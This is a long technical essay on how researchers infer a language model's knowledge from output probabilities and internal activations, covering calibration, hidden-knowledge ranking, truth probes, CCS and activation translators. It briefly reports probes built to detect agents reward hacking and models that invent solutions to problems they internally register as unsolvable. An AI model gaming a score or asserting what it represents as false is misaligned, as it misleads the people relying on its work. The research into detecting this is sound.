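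A tester could also state in the prompt that the strip turned blue and read off the probability of contamination directly. Suppose this gives 0.40 instead of 0.155. The two results can differ because a language model need not give the same probability to "the well is contaminated and the strip turned blue" and "the strip turned blue and the well is contaminated", which are different texts. The model's probabilities would then imply two different answers, and the definition of implicit knowledge gives no reason to prefer either.

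*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mismatches in pretrained models with up to about 15 billion weights. One test compared how probable a model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as someone's favourite author, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." It also measured how probable that sentence was after each author's name, and used Bayes' theorem to work out how far the odds should have moved. Over 6,460 such comparisons, the largest Qwen model tested moved the odds in the right direction 76% of the time, and its changes correlated at 0.74 with the expected ones. But every model moved the odds too little. For this one the slope was 0.48, so its log-odds typically changed by about half as much as they should have. A model that responded that weakly to the blue strip would put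 the chance of contamination at 5.6% instead of 15.5%.

Larger models were generally more consistent. But *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments by Falck and colleagues in which modern models failed another test of coherence. To pass, a model's predictions must behave like those of a Bayesian forecaster, who changes predictions as data come in but can't expect them to drift in any particular direction.

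### The probability of a sentence and the probability of a fact

Imran and colleagues themselves doubt that the probability of a string of tokens accurately represents a belief. This is the main objection to inferring what a language model knows from its output probabilities. The model estimates how likely people are to write something, which depends on much more than whether it is true.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate some of the influences. They write the probability of a string $s$ as

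$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is the message that the writer wants to express and $g$ records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. A good model should find "He went to the store" more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", simply because fewer people write about anyone called Cordelia. The term $P(m)$ is the probability that someone would want to express the message, and the formula contains no term for whether the message is true. The same problem affects the invented novel *The Drainage Commissioner*: "Hanneke Prowse" may get a low probability as its author partly because the name is rare.

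*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Models can also reproduce widespread errors. If 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that imitates them accurately will say so in one conversation out of ten. It would be absurd to conclude that the model gives a flat Earth a probability of 10%, or that it should.

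Careful comparisons can remove some of these influences. Hongler and colleagues suggest measuring the probability of a statement $s$ after "The following statement is true" and again after "The following statement is false":

$$\Delta(s) = \log P(s \mid \text{true}) - \log P(s \mid \text{false}).$$

A positive difference between the statement's two probabilities counts as a vote for "true". Because the statement is the same both times, a rare name or an awkward phrase should lower both probabilities by similar amounts. The comparison still depends on which statements people describe as true, so a popular myth could be scored as true.

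There is good evidence that a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how likely its answers are to be correct on ordinary factual questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 of a model's answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pretrained models, including those with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning.

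One proposed explanation for why pretrained models are calibrated is that pretraining removes easy errors. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its most probable answers in such cases. It can learn this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. But this argument explains calibration to the text, which matches calibration to the facts only when the text is right, as it usually is on trivia questions. Where most writers are wrong, the same training would make a model confident in their mistake.

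### What assistant training does to the probabilities

Training a model to be a helpful assistant changes what its probabilities mean. Wagner and Abend use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that guesses heads 60% of the time and tails the rest of the time will be right on 52% of tosses, while one that always guesses heads will be right on 60%. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1, even if the model has accurate information about the coin. Wagner and Abend conclude that it is a mistake to treat this as overconfidence, because the model's probabilities now describe what it should say rather than how likely an event is.

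Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues fit this account. They compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and a version that had learned to imitate good answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version, which had also learned to favour the better of two answers, was badly miscalibrated. Many of the other assistant models they tested were overconfident. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so an assistant's probabilities may be a compromise between predicting text and choosing the best reply.

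Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability in words or figures. They acknowledge that models often do this badly, but think better training could fix it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also treats a stated number as a separate source of evidence from the output probabilities. But relying on stated numbers means going back to explicit knowledge, and a model that has learned to refuse a question may not state a number.

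Refusals also complicate the output probabilities. Suppose an assistant gets the question about *The Drainage Commissioner* and puts 96% of its probability on apologies, 3% on Prowse and 1% on all other names together. If the tester leaves out the apologies and rescales the rest, the probability of Prowse rises from 3% to 75%.

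## Ranking answers by output probabilities and by internal activations

Leaving out the apologies raises the probability of "Prowse" from 3% to 75%, but either way her name ranks above every other novelist's. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by this kind of ranking. They measure how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Because the score can come from anywhere in the model, they can compare output probabilities and activations on the same test.

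### Counting pairs of answers

Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including different ways of writing the same name, and let $W$ be the set of plausible incorrect answers. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, relative to that scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right].$$

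The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as a failure. Scoring the answers at random would give about 0.5. The full measure, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings of the question. A model has perfect knowledge of the fact, written $K^* = 1$, if $K = 1$, meaning every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one under every wording.

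Suppose a tester asks a model who wrote *The Drainage Commissioner*, an invented novel, and scores two correct forms of the author's name and five incorrect names. The numbers are also invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muriel Spark | No | 0.300 | 0.35 |
| Hanneke Prowse | Yes | 0.010 | 0.62 |
| Iris Murdoch | No | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Barbara Pym | No | 0.006 | 0.30 |
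| H. Prowse | Yes | 0.004 | 0.41 |
| Penelope Fitzgerald | No | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Anita Brookner | No | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The two correct and five incorrect names form 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. "Hanneke Prowse" has a higher output probability than four of the incorrect names, and "H. Prowse" has a higher one than two, so $K_q = 6/10$ for output probability. The probe ranks all ten pairs correctly, so $K_q = 1$ for the probe.

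Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ facts if some internal score $T$ does better on average than every external score, by a margin $\Delta$ large enough to rule out chance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) + \Delta .$$

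Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all external scores. The example doesn't meet this definition, because it covers only one fact and one external score. The same model might rank the names perfectly if the tester showed it each name in turn and asked whether that name was right.

$K_q$ resembles AUC, a standard measure of the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC usually pools the answers to many questions, so a probe can do well just by recognising easy questions. $K_q$ compares only answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that this difference matters. Early in a model's reasoning, its activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions that already accounted for each question's difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the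 same question.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. A capital city would be easier to guess, since there are only about 200.

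For each question, the researchers took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and sampled 1,000 more. This supplied incorrect answers that the model itself produces. For the 64% of questions where the model never produced the recorded correct answer, they added it. A larger model from another family labelled every answer as correct or incorrect. After checking 1,080 labels by hand, the researchers estimated that the labels were over 99% accurate. Accepting only exact matches with the recorded answer would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

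They then compared three external scores with one internal score. The first external score was the probability of the whole answer. This probability falls as an answer gets longer, so the second score adjusted for length by taking its $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.1 scores about 0.32. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question and one proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "correct" as the score. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after it had processed a question and an answer.

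The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and each difference was statistically significant. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms. For example, if the best external score had a $K$ of 0.6, a 40% higher $K$ would be 0.84.

The researchers also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The table compares its choices with the model's ordinary answers.

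| Model | Probe's relative advantage in $K$ | Accuracy of ordinary answers | Accuracy of answers the probe chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| Average | 40% | 21.2% | 23.7% |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability gave an accuracy of 22.3%. P(True) was the best external score in every setting, but Gekhman and colleagues don't report the accuracy of choosing answers with it, so some of the probe's gain may be available without looking at activations.

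Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least from having the probe choose the answer. This can happen because $K$ depends on how every correct form of an answer is ranked, while choosing a correct answer only requires one of them to come first. Suppose there are two correct answers and three incorrect ones. A score that ranks one correct answer first and the other last gets three of the six pairs right. A score that ranks an incorrect answer first, followed by both correct ones, gets four pairs right even though its top answer is wrong.

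The researchers ran a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question. The probe again did better on all four relations, by an average of 12.5%. That is close to the figure for Llama, which has a quarter as many weights, so these results don't show whether larger models have less hidden knowledge.

They also do not show where it comes from. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that assistant training may concentrate probability on a single answer, making other answers improbable even if the model still has information about whether they are correct. They also suggest that this training may reward a fluent style over accuracy. Testing either idea would require comparing assistants with the pretrained models they came from, but the study used only assistants.

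### Correct answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. Under a stricter count, which required that no correct form had appeared and that the recorded answer had a probability below 1%, this happened for 7.2% of questions.

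One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted probability ranked two, and P(True) ranked five. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

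However, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. These scores estimate the probability that each answer is correct, so someone using the probe to judge each answer separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have rejected both. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that the correct answers score higher than a particular set of alternatives. The result therefore also depends on which alternatives are included. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scoring methods would have ranked them correctly.

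The probe's training should have biased it against answers that were unusual for the model, so it is unlikely to have favoured the recorded answers just because they were unusual. The correct answers in its training data were the model's own most probable ones, while the incorrect answers were sampled at a high temperature. A probe that had only learned to tell probable answers from improbable ones would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

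When the researchers added the recorded answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time, up from 23.7%. This shows that producing the right candidate can be a bigger obstacle than recognising it, though the method isn't usable in practice because it requires having the answer already.

### A trained score against untrained ones

The probe had an advantage over the external scores because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. They did no comparable training with the output probabilities.

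The most obvious worry is that the probe learned facts from its training data, so its results reflect those facts rather than the model's knowledge. To prevent this, the researchers made sure that no subject (such as a person or product) or answer from the training questions appeared in the test. They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions and answers, or on the model's token representations before any layer had processed them. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, these classifiers were right 49 to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 64% of the time.

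Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly. In an ordinary sample of a model's answers, most of the correct ones come from questions it usually gets right, and most of the incorrect ones from questions it usually gets wrong. A probe trained on such a sample might learn only to tell these two kinds of question apart, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

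These are good replies to the worry about imported facts, but the comparison is still uneven. A probe can learn from labels which activation patterns go with correct answers. A classifier could also learn from labels how best to combine P(True) with an answer's probability and length. Its output would still be an external score under the definition, but the study didn't include such a classifier.

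The definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, but the study tested only three external scores. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured. Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge, but a better external score might also do so.

Taken literally, the definition might leave very little hidden knowledge to find. A model gets its token scores by multiplying its final activations $h$ by a fixed grid of weights. At temperature 1, the output probabilities of any two tokens $i$ and $j$ therefore satisfy

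$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h ,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of weights for token $i$. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 possible tokens but only 4,096 final activations. Someone with the complete list of probabilities would have far more equations than unknowns, and could normally solve them for $h$. They could then apply a probe to the result, and this would count as an external score because it started from nothing but output probabilities. It might do nearly as well as the best internal score, since Gekhman and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they trained probes on the last layers.

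The definition therefore makes sense only with a limit on the complexity of external scores, just as usable information depends on a fixed class of readers. With such a limit, the study's result is that a simple scoring method trained on activations ranks answers better than three common untrained methods that use outputs.

### Stronger tests of the outputs

Several experiments from 2026 compared activations with stronger output-based methods. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier to predict a model's mistakes from its answer, its output probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples and the text of the question. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding a score from the model's activations raised the classifier's AUC by 0.029 for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.060 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model.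 The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the classifier could also use the full text of Llama's response.

In a second task, where the models had to name entries in security catalogues, activations added only 0.002 and 0.004. This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge, because the same catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and test data, and the classifier could learn from the labels which ones were made up. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.98. The multiple-choice result is more informative and suggests that activations keep a small advantage after the output side is trained. But it pools different questions, so it doesn't directly test how well activations rank the answers to one question.

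Comparing activations with a weak external score can exaggerate their advantage. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay in that direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this score beat the probability of the answer's text by up to 32 percentage points on factual multiple-choice tests. But P(True), another external score, also beat that probability in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tested, so a large gain over text probability doesn't show that activations would beat the best external score.

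Even P(True) may not be the best external score, because the model evaluates one answer at a time and can't compare the candidates directly. A tester could instead show the model a lettered list of candidates and read off the probability of each letter. A list of up to 1,000 names would be unwieldy, but the tester could present them in small groups. Direct comparison might help in cases like the Volvo example, where P(True) was the same for a right and a wrong answer.

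Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They gave models 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, said yes every time. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for the valid conclusions:

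| Model | AUC of the yes–no difference | AUC of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's cut-off was in the wrong place. When Villuri and colleagues moved it, without using the activations, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had much the same effect. The pretrained version was also heavily biased towards "yes", so assistant training didn't create the problem.

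This is a strong objection to calling knowledge hidden just because a probe does better than the model's answers, but it is weaker against the 40% gap. P(True) ranks answers by the same kind of difference between two scores, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the ranking, so Gekhman and colleagues had already removed the effect of a badly placed cut-off. The small gap that Villuri and colleagues found in the 8-billion-weight model may also reflect the task, since the prompt contained all the premises and the model didn't have to recall anything from its weights.

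Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions, and found that ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, could match or beat a probe at predicting which conclusions were correct. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were obviously wrong. This problem is less likely to affect Gekhman and colleagues' results, because their answers were short names and their text-only classifiers did no better than chance.

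A different gap appears when models compare numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report that models make mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10<sup>2</sup> is larger than 580, even though a linear probe on smaller models can recover the size of such numbers with an error of about 2.3%. The activations contain the information needed for the comparison, but that alone doesn't show that the model has compared the numbers.

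### Correct answers close to the top

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge in the output probabilities themselves. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. They propose a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the $k$ most probable tokens:

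$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{\text{questions with the correct answer in the top } k}{\text{all questions}} .$$

On questions drawn from a database version of Wikipedia, they report 17.2% for Llama 3 8B at $k = 1$. At $k = 5$, their detailed results range from 37% for obscure subjects to 48% for popular ones, which doesn't match the 57.9% given in the main text. At $k = 50$, the range is 77% to 83%.

Gekhman and colleagues would call this external knowledge at most, because anyone can find it in the output probabilities without looking at the activations. If "Olympia" comes second to "Seattle", the output score has ranked that pair incorrectly. This is evidence of hidden knowledge only if an internal score does better. Hits@k also ignores how far behind the correct answer is. The correct answer about the B58 bus, "Volvo", was the second most probable of the six, but "BMW" was more than 60 times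 as probable.

The Hits@k figures are also high partly because the matching rule is very generous. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Chris" would be a hit for "Paris". With 50 or 100 candidate tokens, some hits will occur by chance, and Tao and colleagues don't report how often a wrong answer of the same type would match.

Their other experiment is more convincing because the model had to give a complete answer. The prompt had told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list, took the most probable token that remained and let the model continue from there. On popular subjects, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 11.2% to 23.0%. The 8-billion-weight version improved only from 9.8% to 13.6%, far below its Hits@5 score of 48%. So permission to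 say "unsure" suppresses some correct answers, but many of the hits don't lead to correct answers when the model has to give a complete answer.

### Reasoning and newer models

The models in *Inside-Out* answered questions and judged answers without reasoning first. But *Thinking to Recall* found, in tests that included the same four relations, that reasoning can bring up answers a model almost never gives directly. Gekhman and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this share for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

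Some of the knowledge that looks hidden in a direct test may therefore come out when a model can reason. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that, with the right context in the prompt, a model may be able to recall a fact that seemed available only from its activations. A score based on output probabilities still counts as external if the model reasons first or gets a more helpful prompt. A tester could let the model reason about each proposed answer before reading off P(True), and then measure how much of the 40% gap remains.

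Nobody seems to have repeated the full ranking test on a model released in 2026. The test is expensive because each question requires generating, labelling and scoring hundreds of answers. It also requires access to the model's activations, which only a company's own staff have for most leading commercial models.

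## Probes and translators, and whose knowledge they show

Probes and activation translators are tools for working out what a model's activations mean. A probe reads one chosen property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. An activation translator is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences. However, a probe may compute an answer that the model never computed, and a translator may supply facts that the model never learned.

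### Training a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They collected 6,084 statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, about half of them false, and ran each one through OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook. They recorded the activations at each statement's last token, since only these can reflect the whole statement.

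The simplest kind of probe is a linear reader, which turns a weighted sum of the activations $h$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ moves towards 1 for statements labelled true and towards 0 for statements labelled false. The language model's weights stay fixed. Azaria and Mitchell used a more powerful probe, a small network with four layers. They trained it on statements about five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned something more general than a pattern specific to one subject, such as cities. It did fairly well. Researchers often train a separate probe on every layer of a model and keep the best one. They then have to test that probe on statements they didn't use to choose it, because the best of many probes will look good partly by luck.

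A high score shows that the activations carry information about the labels in a form that this kind of probe can use, but not that the model has computed the property itself. Suppose a model reads "570 or 580" and its activations contain the size of each number, $a$ and $b$. A linear probe that learns to detect when the first number is larger can weight $a$ by 1 and $b$ by −1. It will always be right, even if nothing in the model compares the two numbers, because the probe does the subtraction. A probe with several layers can do much more computation of its own.

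One control is to train the same kind of probe on the text alone, or on the activations before any layer has processed them, as Gekhman and colleagues did. If that probe does just as well, we can learn little about the model's processing from the original probe's score. Another control tests whether the model uses the property. In this method, called steering, researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model runs and check whether what it writes changes.

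### Probes that fail on new material

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a 30-billion-weight Llama model and at first got similarly good results. They then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes trained only on statements without negation did worse than chance. Probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts even when their training data included the original versions of those facts and 550 labelled negations about companies.

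A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so one that is usually wrong has learned something that stays the same when a sentence is negated. For example, it may have learned to recognise words that belong together, such as "earth", "orbit" and "sun", whether or not the sentence contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that there was still no lie detector for language models.

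More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but people can still only label statements they know to be true or false, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed. A probe that had learned to detect whether a statement is widely believed would therefore score about as well on labelled data as one that had learned to detect truth. Their results would differ on questions where most people are wrong or nobody knows the answer, which is where a probe for truth would be most useful.

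Even probes that work well on one task may fail on another. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in particular tokens, and that probes detect errors much better when they read those tokens. But probes trained to detect errors on one dataset didn't generalise to others. The researchers conclude that models encode truthfulness in several ways, with no universal code. A developer could still use a probe on the task it was trained for, but couldn't assume that it works elsewhere.

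Claims about what models know still rest on probes. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies cheating by AI agents to get a high score instead of doing the task, and built probes to detect this behaviour as it happens. Such a probe is a useful alarm if the signal is reliable where people use it. Showing that a model knows it is cheating would take more evidence, because a signal could accompany cheating without representing it as cheating.

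### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels. It searches a model's activations for something that behaves as a belief should, in that a model that holds a statement to be true should hold its negation to be false.

The method starts with pairs of texts, such as a question followed by "yes" ($x^+$) and the same question followed by "no" ($x^-$). It records the activations for both and then normalises them, which includes subtracting the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no". Without this step, a probe could meet the method's requirements by checking which of the two words the text ends with. Finally, it trains a probe $p$ to make the following loss as small as possible over $n$ pairs:

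$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(1-p(x_i^+)-p(x_i^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big].$$

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second part rewards it for making one of the two probabilities small. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.16, and it could reduce this to 0.0001 by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Because the loss pushes every answer towards certainty, the probe's probabilities can't show how confident the model is. The loss also doesn't settle which of the two sides is "true", so researchers report the accuracy of whichever reading scores higher, and the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

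Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. But on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots, accuracy was 62.1%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on Llama with short factual statements and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The loss was very low (0.002 to 0.004 for linear probes), so the method had found something consistent, but it had almost nothing to do with truth.

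### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained how this can happen. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of a question $q$, such as whether it mentions an animal, with $h(q)=1$ for yes and 0 for no. Now consider a probe that gives

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1-h(q).$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. CCS combines the probabilities into a verdict on the question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and here the verdict is

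$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q) + 1 - (1-h(q))\big] = h(q).$$

A probe that detects animals gets a perfect score, and so would one that detects truth. Both have the same loss, so the result depends on which feature is easiest to find in the activations.

To test this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to half of the pairs and "shed" to the other half. CCS often produced a classifier that detected which word had been added instead of which statements were true. Two simpler methods, which look for the main pattern in the activations without using CCS's loss, did the same. One of them sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. Without the added words, it matched CCS's accuracy and gave steadier results.

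In another experiment, the texts described someone else's opinion, and the methods learned to predict that opinion, especially when the text made it prominent. This failure matters more in practice than the one with bananas, because a language model has to track what many people think to predict what they will write, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone else's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a very capable model would also represent the views of other capable AI systems, so a search for consistent beliefs might find those of a character the model is simulating.

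In an online discussion of the work, one reader thought that the banana result contradicted the mathematics. A probe that detects "banana" should give 1 to both versions of a question that contains the word, and the first part of the loss would then be $(1-1-1)^2 = 1$, which is very high. One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features:

| Added word | Version | Probe's output |
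|---|---|---|
| banana | yes | 1 |
| banana | no | 0 |
| shed | yes | 0 |
| shed | no | 1 |

The outputs for each question add up to 1, and the verdict is 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed". A linear probe can't compute this XOR pattern from two separate numbers, so the model's activations must already contain the combination. The reader said it would be shocking if models did this for features in general. For example, a labelled probe trained only on texts with "banana" might then do no better than chance on texts with "shed", which isn't what usually happens. The researcher expected ordinary probes to transfer well, because a simple feature stands out more than a combination does. The normalisation in CCS removes the simple difference between "yes" and "no" but leaves the combination in place.

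Normalising away every such combination would remove the answer as well as the banana combinations, because CCS needs a combination of the same kind to work as intended. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the correct probe has to give 1 both to a positive review with "yes" and to a negative review with "no".

The proof applies only to this loss, and it doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every feature. Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with AI safety, but only about 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods that search for consistency without labels. Another commenter doubted that a purely pretrained model has any knowledge of its own to find, since it learns only to imitate writers. On that view, the closest thing would be an average of human opinion before the model adjusts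 it to suit a particular writer.

### Whether a problem is solvable and whether the model admits it

If a model's activations track both what is true and what the model will say, separate probes might tell the two apart. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tried this with 313 ordinary mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,170 as the answer to an unsolvable problem that asks for the number of licence plates with two different letters, "and the two letters must be the same".

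For each model, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. Both read activations from 20 points in the model's written solution. For the licence-plate problem, the first probe predicted "unsolvable" and the second predicted that the model would treat it as solvable. The table gives each probe's AUC and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

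| Model | AUC: is it solvable? | AUC: does the model treat it as solvable? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

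The directions clearly differ, but they aren't independent. Two random directions among thousands of activations would have a similarity very close to 0.

Xiros and colleagues conclude that when a model makes up a solution, what it says has usually changed while its knowledge has stayed the same. For instance, when they told Gemma that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the second probe's prediction changed in 55.2% of cases, and only the first's changed in 8.4%. But the way they trained the probes makes such a result likely. A problem's solvability doesn't depend on the prompt, and the training data included activations from all the prompts. The first probe therefore learned to ignore differences between prompts, while the second learned to follow them whenever they affected the model's answer. The first probe's labels also came from the dataset, so its success shows that the activations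 carry information about solvability, but not necessarily that the model recognises when a problem can't be solved.

Steering Qwen3-4B's activations along either direction made the model reject more problems, both solvable and unsolvable. At high strengths, steering along the second direction, or along both combined, made it reject roughly 60 to 80% of the solvable problems, compared with 1% normally. The researchers then steered only at tokens where the first probe gave "unsolvable" a probability above one half. This spared most solvable problems from rejection and still made the model reject more of the unsolvable ones. The same approach worked in the 30-billion-weight Qwen model. This is useful engineering, but part of the improvement comes from the probe, which had learned from correct labels when to intervene.

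In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the activations as intended, and the probes registered the change, but the models answered unsolvable problems as often as before. The probes had found an easily read property that, as far as this test could show, did not affect whether the models answered. Such a property would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief affect what the model does.

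### Asking another model to describe the activations

An activation translator can in principle describe anything, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. To use a translator, a researcher runs a text through the model under study, called the target, and copies the activations from one or more tokens. The researcher then inserts them into a second model, usually a copy of the target, where it would normally process a word. The second model also receives a request in plain English, such as "What is the name of the city?", and writes an answer. Some methods use the second model as it is, while others first train it on activations paired with questions and answers. Some of these trained translators are called activation oracles.

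Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the translator needs the activations at all. A common test of translators uses facts such as the currency of the United States. The researchers gave the same questions to a copy of the model that received the original text instead of the activations:

| Model | Trained translator | Untrained translator | Same model, given only the text |
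|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
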